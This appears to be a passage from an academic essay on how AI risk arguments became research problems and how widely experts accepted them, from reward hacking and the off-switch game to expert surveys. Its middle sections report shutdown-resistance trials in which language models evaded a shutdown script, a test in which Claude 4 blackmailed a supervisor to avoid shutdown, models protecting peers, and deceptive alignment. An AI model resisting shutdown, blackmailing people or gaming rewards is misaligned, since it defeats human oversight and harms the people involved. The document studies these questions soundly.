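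By then a researcher could evidently sign a text about existential risk and remain respectable. But the Asilomar principles state what people ought to do, so no experiment could refute them. People show where they stand by signing or declining to sign, which makes the principles closer to Foucault's doctrine than to the propositions of a discipline. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a technical paper that appeared between the two conferences, gave AI researchers more to test.

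## How were the arguments restated as research problems?

In June 2016, six researchers from Google's deep learning group, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley described in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* how a robot might go wrong while cleaning an office (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). They focused on accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They said little about superintelligence, but the faults they described belong to the third step of the AI risk argument, the difficulty of giving a system the intended goal.

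Other researchers restated the fourth step, that a system with a faulty goal has reason to resist correction, first as a game, then as a theorem, and then as an experiment with countable results. Each version makes its own assumptions, so support for one version strengthens the original argument only to the extent that those assumptions also apply to it.

### The cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design went wrong. A designer may write down the wrong objective, know the right one but be unable to check it often enough, or have the right one and still get bad behaviour from the learning process. They divide these faults into five problems.

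| Problem | Where the fault lies | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The objective covers the task and ignores everything else | Knock over a vase because that route is faster |
| Reward hacking | The objective has an easy solution that the designer did not intend | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Checking the real objective costs too much to do often | Throw out a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers |
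| Safe exploration | Trying out new actions can do serious damage | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket |
| Distributional shift | The workplace differs from the training environment | Try to wash the office pets |

The designer can deduct points for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything else in an office that a robot could damage. If the designer deducts points for any change to the office, the robot gains by stopping other people from changing things. Another remedy is to penalise the robot's influence, measured by how precisely its actions control what happens. On that measure, a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as a single bit, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone. The penalty could also lead a robot to smash the vase, because doing so removes its option of smashing it later.

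Amodei and colleagues chose everyday examples because public discussion had concentrated on extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent agent with a badly specified objective, and they thought this could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They did not call the scenarios false, and they expected the same problems to matter more as systems became more capable. They hoped their work would be useful against both short-term and long-term risks. Researchers could work on all five problems whether they thought superintelligence was impossible or expected it within ten years.

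They also kept some distance from the people who had made the arguments first. They discuss Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's institute under the heading "Futurist Community", and describe the institute's work as more philosophical than their own. In a parenthesis, they call the possibility that a system might stop people from switching it off "an interesting problem in its own right".

### New objects and familiar instruments

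In terms of Foucault's conditions for belonging to a discipline, the arguments acquired an object that researchers could examine. Bostrom had written about the goals of a future superintelligence, whereas Amodei and colleagues wrote about the difference between what a designer wants and what a trained system does. That difference exists in ordinary systems. A researcher can alter the objective, retrain the system and measure whether the difference has grown.

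The paper drew on methods already familiar to machine learning researchers. Much of it concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The suggested experiments are of a kind that these researchers routinely ran. One is to train a speech recogniser on standard recordings and test whether its confidence still matches its accuracy when speakers have an accent or the room is noisy.

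The theoretical horizon had also changed. The slow pace of AI had disappointed the AAAI panel of 2008–09, but by 2016 AI had progressed rapidly in computer vision, video games and the board game Go, and developers were giving systems more autonomy. Amodei and colleagues suggest that side effects and reward hacking had received little study because they become dangerous only when a system has some sophistication and operates in a fairly complex environment.

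The field took up some parts of the restated problem more than others. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 safety papers, most of them peer-reviewed, in *AI Safety for Everyone* and found that the yearly number had been growing since 2016. They sorted the risks in these papers into eight types. The most common was noise and outliers, which covers faults such as a classifier failing on corrupted images. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether a system would accept correction.

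Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues an older tradition of engineering safety and need not centre on extinction. Their search favoured this result because it used words such as "safe" and "robust", which brought in many papers that people would have written without any AI risk argument. It also left out online forums, much of the companies' unreviewed research, and everything after November 2023. Even so, the ranking suggests that researchers who came to the subject mostly worked on the parts that resembled what they already did.

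Another complaint is that the five problems are too narrow. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of them with real cases and looks for aspects of those cases that the scheme does not adequately address. A scheme built around faults in technical design has no obvious place for a manager's decision to buy a system for a job it cannot do.

### A claim about switching off

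Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation would be a means to almost any end. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explains his reasoning with a robot that is indifferent between life and death but must still avoid death if dying would prevent it from reaching its goal. Stuart Russell, a co-author, had put this more briefly: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

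The argument assumes that the robot has a goal, chooses actions by their expected results, and can represent its own shutdown as one of those results. It also assumes that the robot can do something to prevent the shutdown and that nothing else it values weighs against doing so. It does not assume a survival instinct.

Bostrom generalised the claim in 2012 and used it in *Superintelligence* two years later. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, certain intermediate aims, such as survival and acquiring resources, would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, and many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them.

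Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, challenges the "therefore" by pointing out that an agent may not pursue everything that would help it achieve its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent may also pursue something only within limits. The AI risk argument needs agents that would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and the usefulness of power does not establish that agents would go that far.

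A defender of the thesis can reply that other values keep people from robbing banks, and that it is an open question whether training gives an AI system comparable values. This reply is fair, but it makes the fourth step of the argument depend on the third, because the goal of finishing a task is dangerous only in a system whose other goals don't outweigh it.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put the claim into a form that allowed calculation. They start from Turing's remark in a 1951 radio talk that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Turing mentioned this in passing while discussing how humbled people would feel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made it their research question, and so made Turing a precursor of the field in Canguilhem's sense.

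The game has one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action but does not know its value to the human. It can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or announce the action and wait for the human to let it proceed or switch it off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which.

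| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best because the human lets the good action through and blocks the bad one. The robot's incentive to leave the switch alone is the value of deferring minus the value of the next best choice, which here is 6 − 2 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human this incentive is never negative, and that it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The human's decision provides information about what the human wants without the robot giving anything up.

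The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad, deferring yields 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*. This exceeds 2 only if *e* is below 0.4, so the robot should defer to anyone who is right more than 60 per cent of the time.

Now suppose the robot is 99 per cent sure that the action is good. Acting at once yields 9.8 and deferring yields 9.9 − 10*e*, so bypassing the switch is better if the error rate is above one per cent. The robot's reason to defer weakens as its confidence grows, whether or not that confidence is justified. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes overrule a person. In their example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch.

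The calculations in *The Off-Switch Game* use a bell curve for the robot's uncertainty and a particular formula for human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) rejects both as typically unrealistic and gives a solution for any pattern of belief and error. In that solution, the robot's choice depends on five statistics. Nobody could correct Omohundro's argument this way, because it contained no formula to replace.

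The game's most important assumption is that the robot is trying to maximise the human's utility but is unsure what that is. A robot that takes a fixed objective for granted has an incentive to disable the switch unless the human is perfectly rational. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore offer a way round Omohundro's conclusion only for designers who have already got a machine to aim at what people want, which was a large part of the original problem.

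### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked how many of an agent's possible goals would be best served by avoiding shutdown. They used Markov decision processes, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which list the states an agent can be in, the actions it can take, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, and an optimal policy is a plan that collects the most reward.

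For example, an agent might have to choose between staying permanently in room A, in room B or in shutdown. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these outcomes. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so the agent does best to shut down in those two cases and to stay on in the other four. With ten possible outcomes, shutdown would come first in only one tenth of the arrangements. None of these reward functions includes a term for survival. Shutdown is usually not the best choice because it is only one outcome among many.

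Turner and colleagues proved that the pattern holds in many larger environments, including some that involve chance. In *Pac-Man*, for instance, most reward functions make it best to avoid being caught by the ghosts right away, even though most of these functions are nothing like the game's own score.

They also defined "power" exactly. An agent's power in a state is, roughly, the best result it could achieve from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2, and an agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one can expect 2/3. With *n* states to choose from, the figure is *n*/(*n* + 1), so keeping options open counts as seeking power.

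The word "tend" in the title describes a share of possible goals, not of machines. For any reward function, Turner and colleagues considered every way of reassigning its rewards among states and counted how many favoured each action. They weighted every arrangement equally, though they conceded that real designers try to choose a good one. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, whereas trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to generalise. They also conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but said they did not yet formally understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else.

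Thorstad uses the same counting method to argue against them. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland contains enough states, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. A sensible agent would presumably see that Dreamland amounts to shutdown and value it the same way. If so, the number of states in a diagram is a poor guide to what the agent will do. The theorem still holds, but the objection shows how much the conclusion depends on how the modeller divides the world into states.

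Researchers later tried to bring the theorems closer to real systems. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the result in 2022 to a wider class of decision-makers, and Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar applied it in 2023 to goals that an agent learns in training. Turner has also argued that trained systems do not in general optimise the reward used to train them, which limits how far his theorems apply.

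Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that would have led to the best performance in training. In a situation that training did not cover, most of those goals are better served if the agent stays on. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies that a person who has never come across an unattended albino snake will still not steal it, because what they have learned about other people's property carries over. He argues that current AI systems generalise in a similar way, so a system that complies with ordinary requests to stop will probably comply with unusual ones. He is right that the equal-likelihood assumption is implausible for these systems, but only tests can establish how well a particular system's training carries over.

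The formal work has also led to proposed remedies. Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins on small grids without favoring longer or shorter games. One game ends after two moves unless the agent presses a button to gain three more. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collect both coins. An agent of the new kind chooses at random between the short game and the long one, so it collects fewer coins on average. Thorstad calls such losses a "safety tax", and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely resistance is.

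### Shutdown tests on language models

By 2025 researchers could study the question in language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can also run commands on a computer. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. In each trial, a model worked through a list of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, it learned that running the command again would start a script to shut it down. The experimenters counted a trial as resistance if the model still managed to answer further problems.

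According to Thorstad's account of the results, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the user's message told the model to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Adding that it should comply even if this interfered with the task lowered Grok 4's rate to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when the message said that the instruction took priority over all others.

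The models in these experiments may have resisted shutdown only because they had been told to finish a task and read the shutdown notice as an obstacle to it. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team examined the written reasoning of the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the same set-up. They concluded that the model was misguidedly trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they told it clearly that complying with shutdown came first, the model stopped resisting.

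Thorstad reports two further results from the DeepMind team. Resistance disappeared in three leading models when the prompt explained that they could allow the shutdown by continuing to request the next problem. It also disappeared when the prompt said the purpose of the shutdown was to wipe the model and replace it with a more capable one. A system that highly valued its own survival should have resisted more after learning this.

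The DeepMind result counts strongly against a survival instinct, but Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on one. His robot avoids shutdown because it has been told to fetch the coffee, and the models in the maths test seem to have carried on for much the same reason. The result also counts against a disposition to resist shutdown that is strong enough to override a clear and justified instruction. The AI risk argument does depend on that stronger disposition, since people facing a catastrophe would presumably make their wishes clear.

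Ambiguity also does not explain some of the findings. Grok 4 continued in two thirds of trials even after the message told it to accept shutdown at the expense of its task. Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where a developer puts standing rules for the model. An engineer would not be satisfied with a shutdown control that worked only when the right person worded the instruction in the right way.

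Another test came closer to deliberate manipulation. Thorstad describes how, in 2025, the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 access to the emails of a fictional firm. The model could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In Anthropic's tests, explicit warnings against harmful behaviour did not reliably stop models from doing such things. Because the experimenters had supplied both the threat and the means of countering it, the test shows that a model can do this in a contrived situation, but not how often one would in a real office.

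Fortune (2026) reported on a University of California study of "peer preservation", in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. They did so more often when they knew other models existed in the scenario. Omohundro's reasoning does not predict this behavior, because saving another system does not help a model complete its own task. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing patterns from human writing about people protecting relatives and even strangers, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents. If imitation is the cause, some shutdown resistance may come from the training text and have little to do with the theorems.

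Thorstad thinks the maths test gives little support to fears of catastrophe. It involved no significant harm, it was a single study of a single task, clearer instructions weakened the effect, and most of the resistance came from one model out of thirteen. The last reason is true of the trials with added instructions, but in the trials without them the three most capable models all resisted most of the time. Developers have since released more capable models, so the rates, high or low, may not hold for current systems.

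The DeepMind team could test its explanation by taking the other group's set-up, changing a few sentences and seeing what happened. If resistance had continued, the explanation would have failed. More games of checkers could not have settled the 1960 dispute between Wiener and Samuel, but an overstated claim about shutdown can now be tested, so it can be what Foucault called a disciplined error.

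Such checks may be uncommon. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. Nine discussed their limitations seriously. He coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent.

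### What the restatement left out

None of these versions includes Good's intelligence explosion. The cleaning robot does not design better cleaning robots. In Turner and colleagues' model, the environment and the agent's options stay fixed, and the language models in the maths test did not become more capable during it. In the older argument, rapid self-improvement explained how one system might become too strong to stop before anyone could react. Without it, the fifth step, that resistance by a capable system would succeed, needs other support.

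The restated arguments keep the single decisive system only as a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use one robot and one human, and remark that these could stand for all AI systems and the whole human race. But treating all AI systems as one player assumes that they would act together, which critics deny when they argue that many systems would check one another. The game also assumes that the robot can disable its switch. Turner and colleagues say that their agents would generally prevent deactivation "if physically possible", and the experimenters in the maths test left the shutdown script within the model's reach. Each version therefore assumes that resistance can succeed and leaves open only whether a system would attempt it.

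The evidence is best for the third step. Thorstad lists examples, such as an agent that was rewarded when it could see no dry tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. He doubts that we can learn much about advanced systems from such cases, because they come from simple programs with crude rewards, whereas language models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused, for good moral reasons. But Claude 4 could presumably have explained why its blackmail was wrong, so a model's answer to a question about ethics is weak evidence of how it will act when it has a task to finish.

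The evidence for the fourth step is mixed. Some capable models have continued with a task when they should have stopped, although nobody programmed them to value survival, so critics who thought this impossible were wrong. But clear instructions removed most of the behaviour in the maths test, which favours the critics who expect developers to correct faults as they appear. The original argument also assumes that resistance would persist in systems powerful enough to do great harm, that instructions and further training would fail to remove it, and that people and other systems could not contain it. No experiment described here tests all three assumptions together.

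A passed test is also hard to interpret. Navaie notes that an advanced system might hide its faults during an evaluation, so that an apparent pass "may itself be evidence of deceptive alignment", in which the system only appears to share its designers' aims. This worry is reasonable for any test that a system can recognise. But a researcher who counted resistance as evidence of danger, and compliance as evidence of concealed danger, would hold a claim that no result could show to be false, which was Canguilhem's mark of a false science. To avoid this, researchers have to say before the test which result would lower their estimate of the risk.

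## How widely were the arguments admitted by 2026?

In 2012 and 2013, shortly before *Superintelligence* came out, Nick Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent a questionnaire to four groups of experts to find out how opinion on superintelligent machines was distributed. They explained in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) that some people worried about such machines while others ignored the subject or considered it science fiction. By 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* could state as background that the question of extinction had moved from the margins to mainstream scientific and policy debate.

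This is broadly right, but "AI danger" can mean misuse, loss of control, extinction, or any of these within a few years. Experts have admitted some of these claims into debate much more fully than others.

### Admission and agreement

A field's members show that they have admitted an argument by doing work that takes effort, such as reviewing papers, awarding grants or defending an official report to the governments that asked for it. A survey answer takes a few seconds and mainly measures agreement.

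Publication is the easiest form of admission to check. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews the research for governments, cites a 2024 article on managing extreme AI risks in *Science*, which had published Wiener and Samuel in 1960. It also cites an argument for near-term human disempowerment in *AI & Society*, a paper on AI and human extinction in *Philosophy & Technology*, and a review of what could cause human extinction in a journal devoted to extinction. These are ordinary scholarly journals, but AI engineers don't usually publish their results in them.

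Surveys are still useful because they reach researchers who haven't written about the subject. A respondent who puts the risk at zero rejects the claim but still treats it as one that can be judged true or false.

### What the surveys found

AI Impacts, a small research project that Musk's grant programme helped to fund in 2015, has run the longest series of surveys. It invites researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first round, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts collected answers for a fourth round in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, gives the main results.

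Oren Etzioni also polled AAAI fellows in 2016 for his article against Bostrom. In 2025, AAAI published a poll of AI researchers together with a report on the future of AI research by a panel that Francesca Rossi led.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170, from four expert groups | 31% | What will the long-run effect of human-level AI be? | About a one in three chance of "bad" or "extremely bad" |
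| Etzioni, 2016 | 80 AAAI fellows | 41% | When will superintelligence arrive? | In 10 to 25 years, 7.5%; later, 67.5%; never, 25% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 authors from two conferences | 21% | How likely is an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as extinction? | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 authors from the same two | 17% | The same | Median 5% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | 15% | How likely is AI to cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment? | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
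| AI Impacts, December 2024 | 1,580 authors from the same six | 10% | The same | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AAAI panel, 2025 | 475 researchers | – | Will scaling up current methods produce human-level general AI? | 76% "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |

In these questions, Etzioni and the AAAI panel asked about the first step of the AI risk argument (whether highly capable systems will exist, and when or by what method), not about danger. Etzioni added the 67.5 per cent who chose "more than 25 years" to the 25 per cent who chose "never", and concluded that 92.5 per cent of the fellows thought superintelligence lay beyond the foreseeable horizon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". A person can expect superintelligence in 2060 and think work on controlling it should begin now, so the poll could not separate Etzioni's supporters from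 his opponents.

Concern probably rose by less than the apparent doubling in the results from December 2024. People who guess at probabilities tend to choose round numbers such as 1, 5 or 10 per cent, so the median can jump from 5 to 10 when a few respondents change their answers. The mean rose by only about two points. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance, according to Portfolio, so the median only just reached 10. It would have fallen back if about another 2 per cent of respondents had chosen a lower number.

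Researchers changed their minds far more about dates than about risk. AI Impacts asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and combines the answers into a year by which the chance is 50 per cent. That year was 2061 in the first survey, in 2016, then 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. Between 2016 and 2023 the expected arrival moved 14 years earlier, while the median risk estimate stayed at 5 per cent. Most respondents evidently did not think that an earlier arrival made the danger greater. Some may have expected safety research to keep pace, and others may have used 5 per cent to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out".

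### Is it an important problem?

One question in the series comes closer to measuring admission. Since 2016, AI Impacts has shown some respondents a short argument by Russell and asked whether it points to an important problem. Russell argues that a system can be dangerous simply because it makes good decisions. If its objective covers only some of the things it can affect, it will often push the rest to extreme values. For example, an irrigation system built only to maximise crop yield will drain the river if the last drop adds anything to the harvest. The passage also covers self-preservation and the pursuit of resources, so it contains the third and fourth steps of the AI risk argument, but it gives no date and does not mention extinction.

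In the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, 11 per cent of respondents said the AI risk problem they were asked about was not a real problem, and 19 per cent said it was real but not important. Another 31 per cent called it moderately important, 34 per cent very important, and 5 per cent among the most important in the field. The combined share for the top two answers rose from 39 per cent in 2016 to 58 per cent in 2022, then fell to 54 per cent in 2023. The share who said the problem was not real had fallen to 4 per cent by 2022. That answer is the closest to what Foucault meant by a monster, and only a minority gave it even in 2016.

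Respondents to the same survey also rated how valuable it was to work on the problem at that time. In 2016, 63 per cent thought it less valuable than working on other problems in the field, a view they could hold while admitting that the problem existed. This was roughly Andrew Ng's position when he compared the subject to overpopulation on Mars.

Even the word "important" is ambiguous in the survey results. *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a commentary on Less Wrong, notes that 41 per cent of respondents called Russell's problem "very important" in 2023, and its author finds it crazy that more people did not rank it among the most important. The commentary also quotes an opposing view, that a problem is important when you have "a reasonable attack" on it, whatever its consequences. On that view, a researcher might rate the problem higher in 2023 than in 2016 because there were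 now experiments to run, even if they were no more afraid of it.

Support for research on minimising AI's risks has also grown. In 2016, 48 per cent of respondents wanted society to give it more priority, and 12 per cent wanted less. In the latest survey, 72 per cent wanted more. Respondents may not have been thinking of human extinction, since research on fraud or faulty medical software would also reduce AI's risks.

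### Who answers, and what the wording does

About 85 per cent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part in its survey. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace 2024) presented the results, and one reader objected that researchers who see little danger may never have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives several replies. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so most recipients could not have known that it would ask about extinction. Of those who answered any question, 95 per cent finished, which suggests that few left in disgust. About a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. The median stayed at 5 per cent when AI Impacts counted only people who had given the subject little or very little thought.

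The last reply is the most convincing, because it shows that enthusiasts did not produce the median. It is weaker evidence of what people who ignored the invitation think, since a researcher who finds all such forecasting silly may have deleted the email whether or not it mentioned extinction. Other biases may run the opposite way. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond, and those who did respond gave higher estimates of the danger. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve. The latest survey probably also includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds researchers to survey.

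Judging whether the arguments were admitted does not require a representative survey, though. About half of the 2,778 respondents put the risk at 5 per cent or more. Even if everyone who ignored the invitation would have answered zero, well over a thousand researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues did not regard the danger as negligible. This refutes the old claim that only outsiders are worried, although the survey cannot establish that the typical AI researcher is.

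These respondents also seem to differ from people who seek the subject out. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard answered a lightly adapted version of the extinction question before an event on the subject. Their median answer was in the 40 to 60 per cent bracket, compared with 5 per cent among AI researchers in 2023.

The wording of the questions has large effects on the answers. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities for set years implied that machines would outperform people at every task in 34 years, while those who gave years for set probabilities said 17. In the latest round, respondents put the automation of all occupations at 2098, 56 years after their date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply, although an occupation seems to be just a collection of tasks. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers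 think about AI in 2022?* mentions that another group asked a similar question about extremely bad outcomes and found a median of 2 per cent rather than 5. Because small changes in a question move the answers this far, the difference between 5 and 10 per cent is weak evidence for any conclusion.

Asking for a probability of extinction also assumes that extinction has a probability. Respondents can reject that assumption only by skipping the question, and very few did. This may mean that the field regards the question as legitimate, or that people who have agreed to complete a survey, often for payment, tend to answer every question. They can do so by repeating a number they have heard, as language models probably do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports estimates obtained by putting the 2023 question to 241 language models, but warns that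 these are not independent judgements and probably echo published polls.

Portfolio describes a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers that asked about their main concern with an open question, to avoid suggesting an answer. Only 3 per cent named existential risk. According to AI Impacts, only 4 per cent of those invited to the survey responded. The two findings are compatible, since a researcher can think an existential catastrophe is possible and still worry mostly about something else.

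Many respondents may also be judging the conclusion without knowing the argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts, of whom 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis behind the argument's fourth step. The people least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned, but a single survey cannot establish whether learning the arguments makes people worry or worried people are more likely to read them. Most of these experts had accepted the topic as respectable without having examined one of the main reasons for concern.

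### Statements and official reports

In May 2023 the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares that risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had changed their minds since 2015, signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Unlike the 2015 open letter, the statement was almost entirely about extinction, so nobody could have signed it thinking it was about better software engineering.

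The statement is brief and gives no probability, date or mechanism, so someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it as readily as someone who expected an AI system to resist shutdown. It made it respectable for a leading researcher to speak of extinction in public, but it contained no claim that other researchers could test.

Governments used more cautious wording. At a summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed a declaration on the most advanced AI systems. They accepted that these systems could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident. The declaration mentions problems of control and of alignment with human intent, but not extinction. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute that year to test advanced models. In February 2025 it renamed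 the body the AI Security Institute and stressed its work on weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. Official bodies seem to find it easiest to defend spending on dangers that existing ministries already handle.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs, grew out of the same summit. Its experts review published evidence for governments and do not recommend policies. Their treatment of loss of control is close to a model of admission without acceptance. They give it the same kind of literature review as the other risks, such as cyber-attacks and unreliable systems, and report that experts disagree about how likely it is.

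In September 2026 Hinton and Bengio published a paper on the pace of AI progress with co-authors including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Senior people at two of the leading companies were now co-authors with the most prominent critics of the field's direction. The paper is stronger evidence about those companies and a few famous professors than about the many researchers who attend the same conferences and have signed nothing.

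### Misuse, control and extinction

The claim that people will use AI to do great harm has been the most widely admitted. Cybernews, an online publication, polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that 37.9 per cent named malicious use as the main danger of the next ten years, and 28.2 per cent named economic and political effects such as the concentration of power. Fewer named systems that pursue goals contrary to human intentions. The sample is small, but larger studies have found a similar pattern. In AI Impacts' latest survey, 83 per cent thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent thought the same of a powerful AI system with badly set goals.

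Arguments about misuse are easy to admit into expert debate because existing disciplines have the objects and methods to assess them. A virologist can judge whether a model's instructions for growing a pathogen would work, and a security engineer can see whether a model's attack on a network succeeded. Neither needs a theory of the model's goals, so agreement about misuse does not support the AI risk argument's claims about systems with goals of their own.

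Reports of expert alarm often conflate catastrophe with extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from several fields rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025, seeing one another's reasoning between rounds. They judged 18 of the risks more than 10 per cent likely to have catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nothing changed. But a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars, and single hurricanes have cost more than that. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the experts, asked for their top three concerns, most often chose weapons and cyber-attacks, at 26.8 per cent, followed by the centralisation of power. It also mentions an earlier forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3 per cent.

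Opinion on loss of control varies considerably by field. In *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) compare alignment researchers with researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination and the mistreatment of workers. They think the root difference may be the likelihood each group assigns to AI that nobody can control. Alignment researchers generally expect such systems to be possible eventually, while AI ethics researchers consider them very unlikely, if not impossible, in the foreseeable future. Bristow and colleagues also stress that many people fit neither description. Even so, a paper that counts as normal science at an alignment workshop may look like a distraction to reviewers from AI ethics.

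Experts who argue about extinction mostly disagree about what will happen and what causes what. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk, of which 106 were pessimistic and 87 optimistic. When they paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions from different speakers, 82 per cent of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37 per cent of pairs about AI and jobs. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of any field, and the method relies on models to fill in premises that speakers left unstated, though two human coders checked the results for thirty speakers.

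Their comparison of Yann LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence cannot be controlled, shows where the dispute lies. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current systems can do. LeCun expects capability to arrive gradually and spread quickly through the industry, so that defences can develop alongside attacks. Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves, and thinks a failure on this scale would allow no second attempt. They disagree about the first and fifth steps of the AI risk argument, which concern how soon very capable systems will come and whether anyone could recover from a mistake. The off-switch game and the shutdown tests address neither step.

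Evidence should in principle settle disagreements of this kind, but so far discussion has not. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which small groups of opposing experts discussed the question for months and their views hardly converged. In the 2023 survey, individual researchers' estimates of the risk ranged from 0 to 100 per cent.

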